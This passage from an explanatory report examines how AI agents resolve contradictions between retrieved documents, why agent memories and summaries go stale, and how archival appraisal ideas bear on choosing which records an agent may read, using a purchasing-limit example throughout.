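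Another approach is to have a separate model read each document. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, tried this on RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions that may have several correct answers, with different numbers of documents supporting each. For example, a question about when Michael Jordan was born has one correct answer for the basketball player and another for a professor of the same name. Some questions also come with false or irrelevant documents. The best ordinary system scored 32.60 out of 100 for exactly correct answers, and performance fell as the number of documents supporting each answer became more uneven.

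In this method, each model first answers from its own document alone. Another model then summarizes the answers, and the first models can defend or revise them over several rounds. With Llama-3.3-70B, this improved accuracy by up to 11.4 points on another set of ambiguous questions and by up to 15.8 points on a test with false documents. The method helps keep a correct answer from being overlooked when only one document supports it. But it doesn't identify copies, so three models would still argue for the old memo's answer.

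### Detecting, classifying and resolving conflicts

Some systems deal with conflicts before the model writes its answer. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into four steps. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes checks that run even earlier, when a document enters the index.

The system first retrieves five documents and compares all ten pairs. A small classifier, trained on 3,000 example pairs, uses the embeddings of the question and both documents to estimate whether the documents conflict. If its confidence is below 0.7, a language model classifies the pair instead. The classifier handles 73% of the pairs alone, which reduces the cost by 62%. The combined method classifies 90.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 95.1% when the language model checks every pair.

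Next, the system labels each conflict as factual, temporal or a matter of opinion, and the label determines how it resolves the conflict. For a temporal conflict, it favours the latest document and mentions the change. For a difference of opinion, it presents every view with its source. For a factual conflict, a language model scores each document from 0 to 1 for authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others. A criterion counts for more when the documents' scores on it differ widely, since equal scores don't help to choose between them. The system then ranks each document by its closeness to an ideal one:

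*C* = *D*⁻ / (*D*⁺ + *D*⁻)

*D*⁺ is the document's distance from an imaginary document with the best score on every criterion, and *D*⁻ is its distance from one with the worst. A document at a distance of 0.2 from the best and 0.6 from the worst scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.75. On 200 factual conflicts, this ranking matched human judges' choice of source 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% for a language model that chose directly.

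Finally, GPT-4o-mini writes an answer that names the sources, notes the conflict and gives a level of confidence. The table compares the share of correct answers with that of ordinary RAG and of a single prompt that asked the same model to find, classify and resolve any conflicts:

| Test set | Ordinary RAG | Single prompt | ConflictRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConflictQA (documents against the model's training) | 49.2% | 63.1% | 68.9% |
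| NQ-Conflict (conflicts that GPT-4o inserted) | 53.4% | 65.3% | 71.4% |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 46.8% | 60.5% | 65.8% |

The single prompt achieved about two-thirds or more of the improvement in every row, so a company could get much of the benefit without building the rest. Some of ConflictRAG's lead may also come from its format, because another language model graded the answers and may have given higher scores to those with notes about conflicts. When Wang, Li and colleagues removed the notes, correctness fell by 2.2 to 2.5 points, which would leave a lead of 3.1 to 3.7 points.

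In further tests on NQ-Conflict, removing the detection step lowered correctness by 16.6 points, and removing the resolution step lowered it by 13.2. Without the classification step, the system treated every conflict as factual, and correctness fell by 7.9 points. When it did classify conflicts, its labels were right 74.3% of the time, and opinions were the hardest to recognize.

The method would still make some of the purchasing agent's mistakes. It has no category for differences of scope, so if it flagged the payment terms of two contracts as a factual conflict, it would pick one of them. It could also mistake the old wiki page for the latest document if someone had made a minor edit to it. Scoring documents on their consistency with each other may reward copies, and the researchers acknowledge that it can favour an incorrect majority. Removing that criterion lowered source-selection accuracy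 by only 2.1 points, so it may be worth removing where staff copy documents freely.

ConflictRAG also checks whether documents conflict with the model's training by comparing the model's answers with and without them. The check was right in 81 of 100 cases. When the answers differ, the system follows the documents, which is sensible for a company's own rules but would have been wrong for Ahmed and colleagues' outdated medical recommendations.

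### Decisions that change during a project

Sometimes the user needs the whole sequence of decisions, and choosing one document would lose it. For *Chronological Knowledge Retrieval*, Kostis, Sanchiz and colleagues (2026) worked with a Belgian construction company whose managers had to read through old minutes to find out when a decision had changed and who had changed it. Their collection contains 60 sets of minutes in French from one building project between January 2022 and June 2024.

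In one example, the November 2023 minutes contain a request to check whether some sprinkler pipes were too far from the ceiling. By late January 2024, new insulation had buried the four sprinkler heads, and the proposal was to turn all four around and move two of them. To save space, the later minutes leave out the original request. Someone who read only the latest minutes would learn the current plan but not how it came about.

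The system divides the minutes into consecutive periods and searches each period separately, so passages from one stage of the project don't displace those from another in the short list of results. A language model answers the question once for each period. Another check merges neighbouring answers that mean the same thing. The user then sees a timeline with the source pages beside it.

Kostis and colleagues tested the search with eight questions from the company's experts. With all 60 documents in one index, the top five pages included an average of 18% of the relevant ones. With the documents split into six periods of ten, the top five for each period included 43% of that period's relevant pages. The share of retrieved pages that were relevant fell from 80% to 71%, and the average time per question rose from about 6 to 28 seconds. Much of the gain in coverage comes from retrieving up to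 30 pages, five per period, instead of five in total. This helps a manager who wants the full history, but it doesn't show that the system is better at recognizing which decision is current.

The researchers did not score the written answers, which are the most important part. The merging step is a particular risk because it keeps the earlier answer's wording. If the check mistook a small amendment for a repetition, the timeline would show the old decision as still in force.

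### When to choose and when to show the conflict

An agent should choose between contradictory documents when the records show which one governs the question, as finance's email does. If the documents differ in scope, the agent can choose if it knows which contract or office the user means. Otherwise, it should ask, or give both answers and say when each applies. It should correct an apparent error only if it has independent evidence of the right figure, such as a second record from finance. When two laboratories disagree, the decision belongs to their managers, so the agent should describe both positions, even if it also recommends one.

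Whether the agent needs to settle the conflict also depends on the decision. For a $20,000 or $60,000 order, the advice is the same under either limit. For a $40,000 order, if the agent cannot tell which limit applies, it can recommend asking finance, because a short delay for an unnecessary approval is better than breaking a rule by skipping a required one.

Models can miss a real disagreement between documents, or respond as if there were one when there isn't. In Cattan and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning and an ordinary prompt handled real disagreements appropriately only 36.2% of the time. It sometimes presented only one view or strongly favoured one. When the sources agreed or some were just outdated, it often hedged or listed several possible answers. Having it identify the type of conflict before answering raised its score on disagreements to 73.3%, but lowered its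 score on questions without a conflict from 78.4% to 74.7%. When the researchers gave it the correct type, it scored 87.9% and 90.1% respectively, so much of the remaining difficulty is in recognizing the type of conflict.

*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) describes a system that chooses how to respond using a measure of uncertainty, which rises when the retrieved documents conflict or contain little evidence. The system answers directly below 0.35, explains the disagreement from 0.35 to 0.65, and declines to give a definite answer above 0.65. On questions with ambiguous evidence, it explained conflicts appropriately in 51.2% of cases, against 35.2% for the best rival system. The share of answers with unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 45.3% to 34.8%. It also declined or gave a non-definite answer more often, in 39.2% of cases against 25.1%.

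However, the amount of uncertainty doesn't show what caused it. The old wiki page and finance's email each clearly support a different limit, and with the system's default settings such a pair produces a mid-range score. The agent would then tell the manager that the sources disagree, even though finance has already settled the question.

An agent can choose an answer and still report the conflict. When Wang, Li and colleagues removed the notes about conflicts from ConflictRAG's output on NQ-Conflict, correctness fell by only 1.3 points, but the transparency rating fell from 4.35 to 1.42 out of 5. The purchasing agent could answer that the order needs finance's approval because the limit has been $25,000 since 1 March 2025, and add that the wiki page still gives $50,000. The manager could then ask someone to correct the page.

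## Flaws carried in an agent's own memory and notes

Correcting the wiki page doesn't remove the old limit from notes that an agent has already written. Many agents save notes between tasks because a model otherwise starts each session without any information from the last one. Some also summarize meetings and edit wiki pages. A summary, memory entry or note that an agent wrote from other records is a derived record. Agents can retrieve a stored derived record like any other document.

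### How a summary becomes a source

Suppose that in February 2025, the purchasing firm's wiki page lists the $50,000 limit with a note that finance is revising it. An agent reads the whole page while handling a $30,000 order and saves one line to its memory: "Managers can approve purchases up to $50,000." The line is correct that day, and the revision doesn't affect this order. But the agent left out the note, which would have given a later reader a reason to check the limit.

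On 1 March finance lowers the limit to $25,000, and this time someone corrects the wiki page, but the agent's memory still has the old limit. In May, the agent relies on that memory to tell a manager that a $40,000 order doesn't need finance's approval, then repeats the old limit in a guide for new managers. A second agent, used by the sales team, finds the guide. Ranking by date would put the guide above the corrected page, and anyone who compared the guide with the first agent's memory would find that they agree. The firm now has to correct both the memory and the guide, which might not mention the wiki page that the old limit came from.

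Agents often distort or omit facts when they write them down. Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, invented facts about fictional users' lives, had a model write chats and emails containing them, and checked what different memory systems stored. The more careful of two writing methods recorded 84.5% of the facts correctly, and the simpler one recorded 74.6%. When a fact was distorted or missing in memory, the system got 24.2% of the questions about it wrong, compared with 1.6% when the fact was intact. The true effect of bad notes could be smaller, because some facts may be hard both to record and to answer questions about, and because the same model graded the memories and the answers.

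### Wrong links and outdated sources

A memory entry can link to the record it came from so that someone can check it, but the link can be wrong. If the purchasing agent's memory of the approval limit linked to the travel policy, a reviewer who followed the link would learn nothing about the limit. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested Mem0, a memory system for agents, and reports that in 62% of the entries in version 2.0.11, the identifier linking an entry to its source belonged to a different person or organization than the text did. The cause is unknown, and in a small check the same version attached the identifiers correctly. With one of the two models tested, an older version sometimes updated an entry's identifier without rewriting the text, so an outdated statement appeared to come from the current source.

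A link can also be correct but lead to a record that someone has since replaced. The agent's memory came from the February version of the wiki page, and a reviewer who opened that version would find that the two match. Changing the link to the current page would falsify the memory's history, so the reviewer needs a second link from the February version to the one that replaced it.

### Which memories an agent checks

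Even when all the links are correct, an agent may not have time to follow every one. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested which links agents choose to follow. An agent at a fictional software company inherited six one-line memories, which its instructions described as "generally reliable". One memory recorded that discounts had raised sales but reduced renewals, and included a warning against using them again. On day 68, a new analysis found that the reported fall in renewals was an error, and discounts were approved, but the memory stayed the same.

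On day 76, the agent could request the source records of two memories. The archive returned each original and any record that had replaced it, so one request for the right source would reveal the change. On day 79, a competitor cut its prices for the second time, and the agent had to choose among five responses, including a discount. Nakayashiki counted a decision as correct if it followed the current record.

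In the primary run, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI requested the source of the discount memory in 20.1% of episodes, compared with the 33.3% expected from choosing two of the six available sources at random. The main comparison used 150 episodes in which the later record had withdrawn the warning and the agents chose their own checks. The agents followed the stale memory in 116 of these (77.3%). They decided correctly in all 32 episodes in which they had requested the right source, but in only 2 of the other 118.

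Nakayashiki then replaced one of each agent's two requests with a request for the right source. Correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 of 150, and further runs gave similar results:

| Test | Correct with the agent's own checks | Correct with one check redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Primary run | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| New wording | 38 of 150 | 147 of 150 |
| Choice of supplier | 38 of 150 | 130 of 150 |
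| Choice of supplier, error fixed | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 |
| Ten other models | 92 of 250 | 247 of 250 |

In the supplier test, the agent's memory contained a warning about a cheap vendor that had since started delivering on time. The test's original text mistakenly allowed only three days to switch to a vendor that needed six weeks to start, so some agents had a good reason to refuse. Models also differed widely in how often they chose to check the right source. In the primary run, which had 25 episodes per model, Claude Opus 5 never did so, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 76% of the time.

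In another variant, which resembles the purchasing agent's dropped caveat, Nakayashiki removed the warning from the memory but left it in the source record, where it still applied. Agents then checked that source much more often, in 66.9% of episodes, yet 32 of 150 decisions went against the warning, compared with 1 of 150 when the memory included it. A summary should therefore keep the source's caveats, even though agents may treat a memory that states a limit as settled and not check it.

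#### Three ways to improve the checks

Agents checked the right source more often when they could request more records. They did so in 5.3% of episodes with one request, 17.0% with two, 41.7% with three and 88.7% with four. With four requests, they did better than the 66.7% expected by chance, and redirecting one of those requests raised correct decisions by only 10.7 percentage points.

Showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory did not clearly help. The share of agents that checked the right source fell by 4.0 points, but the uncertainty range was from a fall of 11.3 points to a rise of 3.3. Three of the six memories had newer records, including the one about discounts, so agents could see from the dates that three sources had changed but not which change mattered.

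Adding a one-sentence instruction to prefer memories that state a limit on one of the actions under consideration worked much better. The instruction didn't identify the stale memory. In a new set of six memories, three stated such limits, and one of those three was stale. With two requests, correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. An instruction to check the oldest memories had no effect.

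That result overstates how well the rule picks out stale memories. An agent that chose two of the three limits at random would include the stale one two-thirds of the time. When agents with the rule had only one request, they checked the stale memory in 43.7% of episodes, compared with 33% expected by chance. Two of the six models did worse than chance.

Nakayashiki also notes that the stale warning always concerned the most tempting action, so a rule about relevance happened to find it. Redirecting a check requires knowing in advance which memory is stale, and a real agent would not know that. All the tests used six memories and one of two scripted scenarios, and they don't show how often memories go stale in practice. The instruction that the memories were reliable may also have discouraged checking.

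The purchasing agent's memory states a limit, so the rule would probably lead the agent to check it. A stale limit can also do more harm than the stale warning in Nakayashiki's tests, because it permits an order that the current limit forbids. The warning only kept the company from doing something that had become acceptable.

### Whether memory systems retire old facts

Memory software could spare the agent some of this checking by retiring a fact when a new one replaces it. Murshed collected 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for, and reported results for 468 of them. Each system received the versions of a fact in order and then a question about the current one. Ordinary similarity search put an outdated version first for 53.0% of the questions.

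Reordering the top two results by date put the current version first in 92.5% of cases. But when Qwen2.5-14B answered from the top five results without seeing their dates, its accuracy fell from 55.8% to 32.9%, because those results still included old versions. Murshed confirmed this with two methods that returned the same first result for every question. The model answered 32.7% of questions correctly with the method that kept old versions and 98.3% with the one that overwrote them. When each result showed its year, the model reached 98.3% with both methods. Dates helped much less in Ahmed and colleagues' tests, where models saw a single document and had no newer version to compare it with.

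Before the software can replace an entry, it has to recognize that two statements concern the same fact. When every statement used the full name, matching full names put the current version first for 97.2% of the questions, but this fell to 16.9% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". The purchasing firm's software could similarly miss that a new "sign-off threshold" replaces an old "approval limit".

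Murshed also tested existing memory systems on 150 of the facts. Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced statements, but its default search did not use the marks and put the current version first for 34.7% of the questions. When Murshed made the search use the marks, the figure rose to 83.3%. Mem0's newer version no longer included the step that checks whether a new statement replaces an old one. These tests used short, formulaic statements and two fairly weak models, so they are better evidence of how such systems can fail than of how often they do.

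### Why marking differs from deleting

Software can also overwrite a fact that still applies. In Spencer's tests, one system filed a permanent allergy in a field for the user's current state of health. When the user caught a cold, the cold replaced the allergy. The error was in the filing, since the replacement step worked as designed. An agent that later recommended a medicine could have missed the allergy. Systems correctly classified how long a fact would last in only 120 of 161 cases.

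If the system had marked the allergy as replaced, someone could have restored it, because a marked entry stays in storage with a note that another entry has replaced it. At the purchasing firm, a marked entry would also let an auditor see which limit applied in February and what the agent had in its memory when it gave its advice. Deletion removes this evidence along with the outdated rule. Murshed tested ERASE, a research method that lets a model rewrite or delete stored facts. With the weaker model, ERASE deleted facts about people the new statement didn't mention, and for 13.3% of the questions, no version of the fact remained in the results.

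Systems that delete entries to save space can do similar damage. In Spencer's tests, one system dropped older material to stay within a size limit, and its accuracy on questions about the earliest events fell from 96.3% after three weeks of history to 72.2% after nine. Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026) report in *MEMOIR* that deleting memories by their estimated usefulness destroyed evidence needed later in 63.6% to 83.9% of the operations they audited. Their system marks a replaced entry as retired and links the new one to both sources, so that someone can undo a mistaken replacement. They have not yet tested this step at scale.

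Marking entries as old helps only if the search uses the marks, and Graphiti's default search did not. Even an entry clearly marked as old can mislead the model that reads it. On questions about past values, Spencer found 79 of 81 answers correct in a system whose current entries mentioned the old value, and 72 of 81 in one that gave the old value its own dated entry. The systems differed in other ways too, so the format may not explain the whole gap. Yadav's small model, by contrast, did best when it saw no old values. An agent could therefore search only current entries by default and open the old ones when a question concerns the past.

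An entry that was wrong from the start needs to be corrected, because deleting it only partly fixes the problem. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) tested this with customer-service tasks for which an agent retrieved a lesson that people had confirmed was wrong. It reports that removing the lesson reduced the error it caused from 50% to 30% of runs, and that correcting the lesson worked better still. *StateWise* (2026) likewise found that deleting a false memory reduced harm but left the agent without information it needed, whereas replacing the memory with verified evidence restored performance.

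### Whether errors compound

If agents keep learning from their own output, one mistake might lead to others. In an early test from *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave an agent 100 correct examples of answering questions about hospital records, and it answered 16.9% of new questions correctly. The figure fell to 13.0% when the agent also saved all its own attempts as examples, but rose to 38.9% when it saved only the correct attempts. A driving agent showed the same pattern, while an agent that detected network attacks hardly changed. Most of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards. The results show that bad examples do harm, and that an agent can benefit from its own output if something filters out the mistakes.

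Repeated rewriting can spoil an agent's notes even when the original material is correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 wrote general lessons from the correct solutions to 33 visual puzzles and updated them repeatedly. Its average accuracy on the same puzzles was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. On a smaller set, writing the lessons from all the solutions at once did no harm, but updating them after each puzzle cut accuracy to roughly half. One cause was that the lessons lost the conditions under which they held, much as the purchasing agent's memory lost its caveat. Keeping the original episodes avoided much of the damage.

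Newer models that managed their own notes also improved at first and then got worse. GPT-5.5 scored 78.0% without memory, peaked at 80.0% with it, and fell to 68.0% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from a peak of 58.0% to 48.0%, still above the 40.0% it scored without memory.

An agent may also rely more on outdated experience as it accumulates. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents succeeded at 46% of new tasks when their conversation included one earlier task with outdated lessons, 33% when it included three, and 26% when it included ten. With valid experience, they succeeded at 97% to 100%. The researchers supplied the increasing amounts of outdated material, so the results show growing reliance on old lessons but don't show that one error produced another.

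Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, propose a way that a faulty rule can return even after someone deletes it. The rule leads an agent to act wrongly, the agent's log records the action, and the agent later derives the same rule from the log. In all four settings the researchers tested, agents did better when they kept only the logs and discarded their self-written guidance after each task. One model succeeded on 54.7% of simulated household tasks this way, against 26.7% when it stored the guidance.

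That comparison shows that storing guidance can be harmful, but not that faulty rules lead to more faulty rules. Wang and colleagues found that rules derived from tasks in which the agent had seen an apparently harmful rule were usually more likely to look harmful themselves. However, they classed a rule as harmful if tasks that used it succeeded less often, and those tasks may have been harder. They describe this as an association and leave the cause open.

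A single error can also fade. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted one false statement in each of 125 conversations with a 7-billion-parameter model and compared them with versions that had the correct statement. In the next turn, the error appeared in answers 58.4 percentage points more often when it had been planted. Twelve turns later, the difference was 4.0 points. The error lasted longer in the model's memory, and a direct question could still bring it out. It persisted most when the system stored each exchange as a separate entry, because later updates did not overwrite it.

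The evidence is therefore fairly strong that bad notes and repeated rewriting lower performance. The idea that one mistake sets off a growing chain of others is still conjecture. None of these experiments followed an error from one agent's notes through a shared wiki to another agent, the path described in the purchasing example.

Correcting an agent's memory may not remove an error completely, because the error can survive in the conversation. Xiao and colleagues found that correcting only the memory reduced the error's remaining effect by 70.2%, correcting only the conversation reduced it by 27.5%, and correcting both reduced it by 98.3%. The purchasing firm would therefore also need to restart any conversation in which the agent had already used the old limit.

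## Choosing which records an agent may read

If the purchasing firm's agent had never read the outdated limit, the firm would have had no notes to correct and no conversations to restart. One way to keep an agent from reading outdated records is to decide in advance which records it can search. Archivists face a related choice because no institution can keep everything. They use the term "appraisal" for deciding which records are worth keeping and for how long, and they have disagreed for a century about who should do it.

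### Who decides what to keep

Jenkinson thought that archivists should not choose which records to keep. According to a paraphrase of his manual in *Who Selects*, from the International Association of Sound and Audiovisual Archives, one reason was that archivists keep records for people who will study subjects nobody has thought of yet, so they have no good basis for deciding what to discard. Selection would also bring the archivist's opinions into evidence that Jenkinson valued because nobody had shaped it for later readers. He left destruction entirely to the officials who made the records. *Reduction of Public Records* contrasts this with the practice in Norway, England, Poland and the Netherlands, where officials had to work with archivists even on the first selection. Under Jenkinson's rule, the firm's finance department alone would decide whether to destroy its old policy. Finance knows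 best whether it still needs the policy, but it could also destroy evidence of its own mistakes.

By the 1950s, governments were producing far more records than they could store. In *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records*, Schellenberg (1956), an archivist at the US National Archives, argued that archivists had to choose which ones to keep, partly because researchers cannot find their way through so much paper. A record's primary value, in his terms, is its usefulness to the office that made it. Its secondary value is its later usefulness to others, which can be evidential or informational. Evidential value comes from what a record shows about how an organization was set up and what it did. Informational value comes from what the record shows about the people, things and conditions the organization dealt with. The firm's old policy has evidential value because it shows how the firm controlled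 its spending, while its supplier files have informational value for someone studying prices. Neither term describes how trustworthy a record is, so a badly made record of an important decision can have high evidential value.

Schellenberg judged the informational value of records by whether the information was available elsewhere, how concentrated and usable it was, and how important it was. He put importance last because archivists can check the other two against facts. One US agency, for example, had copies of the same price-adjustment files in its regional and national offices, and archivists had to compare them to avoid keeping duplicates. The same kind of comparison would let the firm find and remove the pasted copies of its old limit, which is useful because repetition alone can sway a model. Schellenberg gave old records more protection than new ones, since they are often the only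 source left. Archivists in several countries had proposed keeping everything from before a set date, such as 1750 in England. A search system that ranks by recency puts new records ahead of old ones.

Schellenberg wanted archivists to keep evidence of how a government functioned even when they could foresee no use for it. An archivist with experience at Kraft and Ford wrote for the Society of American Archivists that executives and employees in companies tended to ask for pieces of information, not for evidence of how the company had done business. A manager's request for the approval limit is of this usual kind, but an agent needs evidence of how the company did business to explain why finance lowered the limit.

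Terry Cook's method, macroappraisal, starts with an organization's functions rather than its documents. The archivist first works out which activities matter and whom they affect, then looks for the records that document them best. Cook (1999), in *What Is Past Is Prologue*, rejected the criticism that this would favour whatever interests historians of administration. He replied that archivists have to study the administration as part of their method, but don't use it as their measure of value. At the purchasing firm, an archivist would start with the approval of purchases. Because this involves finance, the departments that place orders and the suppliers, the archivist would have a reason to keep the laboratories' objections to the new limit as well as finance's policy.

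Most working organizations instead use retention schedules, which list types of records and how long to keep each. In *AC 03.2026* (2026), the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) reminds federal agencies that an approved schedule must cover every record they create or maintain. But agencies can destroy a record they need for less than 180 days as soon as they have finished with it, unless it has financial or legal uses. They can also destroy a record they used to create a later one once the later one exists. A firm with a similar rule might lose the reasons for a policy change by discarding finance's working notes when the new policy came out.

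### Keeping, reading and presenting as current

A retention schedule settles only whether to keep a record. A company that connects an agent to its files also has to decide whether the agent may read the record, and whether the agent may present its content as current. Software often settles both by default. The NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and recordkeeping* notes that Microsoft's Copilot uses the data an organization stores on network drives or in SharePoint, its file-sharing system. A stored document is then usually a readable one, and if nothing marks it as replaced, the agent may treat it as current. At the purchasing firm, the right answers differ:

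| Record | Keep it? | Let the agent read it? | Present it as current? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance's email setting the $25,000 limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Old wiki page with the $50,000 limit | Yes | Yes, for questions about the past | No |
| Finance's confidential draft of next year's limits | Yes | Only for finance staff | No |
| Identical spare copy of the old page | No | No | No |

National archives have so far given more guidance on keeping AI-related records than on what AI may read. NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), an August memo to federal agencies, applies a legal definition of a record that still uses Schellenberg's two values: agencies keep material as evidence of what they did or for the information in it. An AI system's answer does not become a federal record just because the system produced it, but it may become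 one if officials rely on it for a decision, share it or store it in an agency system for official use. Agencies may then destroy it only under an approved schedule. NARA limits the memo to records management and does not tell agencies which records an AI system may search.

The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* advises staff who accept AI-written text as a final record without checking it to label it as AI-generated and unconfirmed. Under this advice, the purchasing agent's guide for new managers would have carried such a label, and the sales team's agent could have ignored the guide or looked for a better source. The National Archives also advises agencies that they may need to keep the source content behind an AI system's decisions and recommendations. The old wiki page could therefore become more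 important to keep because an agent based bad advice on it.

Guidance on tidying files can make these decisions less clear. In *Using AI to manage the digital heap*, the UK government tells its departments to remove "redundant, obsolete and trivial" material from old repositories, but to keep anything of ongoing value and record their reasons. A withdrawn policy might look obsolete even though an auditor still needs it. The UK's National Archives and Government Digital Service have also studied how to prepare legislation and case law for AI. Horton (2026) reports in *GDS and National Archives pilot highlights importance of data maturity* that they assessed the quality and management of the data before choosing a technology.

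Researchers have mostly studied how AI can help archivists, rather than how recordkeeping principles can help AI. *Archives and AI* (Colavizza, Blanke and colleagues, 2021) reports many experiments in automating appraisal and lists applying recordkeeping principles to AI's own data as future work. The 45 papers that Shinde, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) selected for *AI in Archival Science* were still about using AI to manage records or give people access to them.

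### A test of approved documents

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes software that gives agents only documents marked as published. By default, the software approves new documents automatically, but in a stricter mode someone other than the author has to approve each version. Staff also label documents with terms such as "runbook" (a set of operating instructions) and "incident", and a query can retrieve every published document with a given combination of labels.

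To test this, Sulpovar and colleagues took a small invented collection of company documents and wrote outdated versions of six of them, each contradicting the current version on five facts. They then asked one question about each of the 30 facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the answers and Claude Opus 4.7 graded them. Selection by label covered only approved documents. Keyword search ran once with the old versions in the index and once without them:

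| Method | Old versions in the index? | Correct answers | Average input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by label | No | 29 of 30 (97%) | 215 tokens |
| Keyword search | Yes | 28 of 30 (93%) | 655 tokens |
| Keyword search | No | 27 of 30 (90%) | 725 tokens |

Sulpovar and colleagues report a single run, and the scores differ by only one or two questions. Because the test has so few questions, 29 correct answers are consistent with a true accuracy of about 83% to 99%, and 27 with about 74% to 97%.

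Keyword search did slightly worse without old versions, which also fits poorly with the idea that removing them helps. Selection by label did better than keyword search over the same approved documents, but excluding old versions cannot explain that lead, because neither method could find them. The lead came partly from the labels. For a question about what defines the most serious kind of incident, keyword search returned three documents that did not contain the answer, whereas the labels "runbook" and "incident" led to the right one. The experiment did not test whether an agent would choose those labels itself.

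In the keyword search that included old versions, one of the two errors occurred because the model used an old version and described an error format that the company had since replaced. In a separate test of ten questions on a collection with no old versions, keyword search got nine right and selection by label got eight. Over both tests, selection by label answered 37 of 40 questions correctly and keyword search without old versions answered 36. Selection by label also used about a third as many tokens, a much clearer difference than the one in accuracy.

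Sulpovar has a financial interest in PromptOwl, which owns ContextNest and develops other software that uses it. The other three authors report no such interest. All four caution against treating the result as a benchmark, because they designed every question around a contradiction between an old and a current version. The test also can't measure what is lost by excluding old versions, because every question was about a current fact, so an old version could mislead the model but never supply the answer.

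### Checking for conflicts at entry

A company can also admit documents by default and stop only those that contradict something already in the index. Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026) built such a check in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. When someone uploads a file, the system compares each new chunk with up to 30 similar chunks from other files, and GPT-4o-mini checks each pair for conflicts. If it finds one, the system withholds the new chunk and shows a person both texts with the model's reasons. That person can keep either text or both, or write a replacement.

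The researchers tested the check on 100 documents, each with an original version and one in which two passages gave a different answer to a question. The model judged 617 pairs of chunks. It caught 174 of the 221 pairs that conflicted (78.7%) and wrongly flagged 9 of the 396 that did not. For the 860 chunks, people would have had to make 173 decisions, including 7 about false alarms. A normal set of company files would probably need fewer decisions, because the researchers had planted so many contradictions in the test documents.

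The missed conflicts were typically between chunks that were identical except for one name or number. The model detected the difference but classified it as unimportant. This is a serious weakness for a purchasing firm, where two versions of a policy may differ only in the dollar figure. The check did worse on 190 real contradictions between Wikipedia passages. The model recognized 67.4% of them, but the system would have caught only 59.5%, because some passages were not similar enough for it to compare.

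Longer passages caused more false alarms. The model wrongly flagged 22 of 300 consistent passages when each new passage made one claim, and 56 when each made six. The system accepts the model's verdict only above a confidence threshold, which is meant to trade false alarms against misses. Zahweh and colleagues had set the threshold at 0.40. On the two sets of sentence pairs where they examined the model's confidence, it was never below 0.85 for a reported conflict, so the threshold rejected none of them.

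With the check, an altered chunk was among the five retrieved for the answering model on 18% of the 200 affected questions, down from 85% without it. The effect on answers was smaller. Accuracy was 66.5% with only the original documents, 61.0% with all the altered ones and 63.5% after the check. That 2.5-point gain could be chance, and it depended on a simulated reviewer who resolved every real conflict correctly.

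A human reviewer would also take time. If the firm uploaded finance's email, the system might notice that it contradicted the wiki page and hold it for review. The agent would keep reading the $50,000 limit until someone made a decision. If the reviewer chose the new text, the system would remove the old text from the index, and the agent could no longer look up the earlier limit. Keeping both texts preserves the history and tags the two chunks as a known disagreement. The tag lets a later search warn the user, but it doesn't show which limit applies.

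### What a narrow corpus leaves out

A firm has good reason to limit an agent to a small set of approved documents. Outdated passages lower a model's accuracy even when the current text is beside them, and search gets worse as irrelevant files accumulate. Approval also lets someone who understands purchasing settle a contradiction once, so a model doesn't have to settle it again for every question. And when the advice is wrong, the firm knows who was responsible for the document.

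Approval does not keep a document up to date. The old wiki page may have been approved in 2023, and it will stay approved until someone withdraws it. If the firm lets its agent read approved wiki pages but not messages, the agent will see the error but not finance's email. Chat and email made up most of the simulated company files in EnterpriseRAG-Bench, so this restriction could exclude most of what a company has written. But if the agent could read every message, it would also read rumours and mistakes. The firm could instead let the agent search only messages from the people who set a rule, and have it treat what it finds as a reason to check the approved page.

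A narrow corpus can also leave out dissent. Suppose the laboratories complain that the $25,000 limit delays urgent repairs, and finance chooses which purchasing documents the agent may read. Finance might leave out the complaints because they are not policy. The omission does no harm when a manager asks what the limit is, but if the chief executive asks whether it is working, the agent will have only finance's side.

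Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024), in *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, compare the selection of text for training language models with archival appraisal, and find a similar problem. Developers often keep text that resembles sources they consider good, such as Wikipedia. Research has shown that such filters tend to exclude writing by people from poorer, less educated and rural areas. The makers of one popular dataset, C4, dropped every document that contained a word from a list of "bad words". This removed a disproportionate share of the text that mentioned sexual minorities or was written in African American English, and left some harmful language in. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) still lists the exclusion of text associated with minority identities among the main findings of audits of such datasets.

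Less obvious choices also leave detectable traces in a dataset. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* found that neural networks could often identify which of several similarly filtered datasets a passage came from, and were far better at it than people. The networks could also identify which dataset a model had learned from by its output. These studies show that people can build their preferences into a selection while regarding it as purely technical. However, they concern automatic filters for enormous collections, so they don't show how much bias a finance officer would add by approving 50 pages.

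#### "Why did we change this?"

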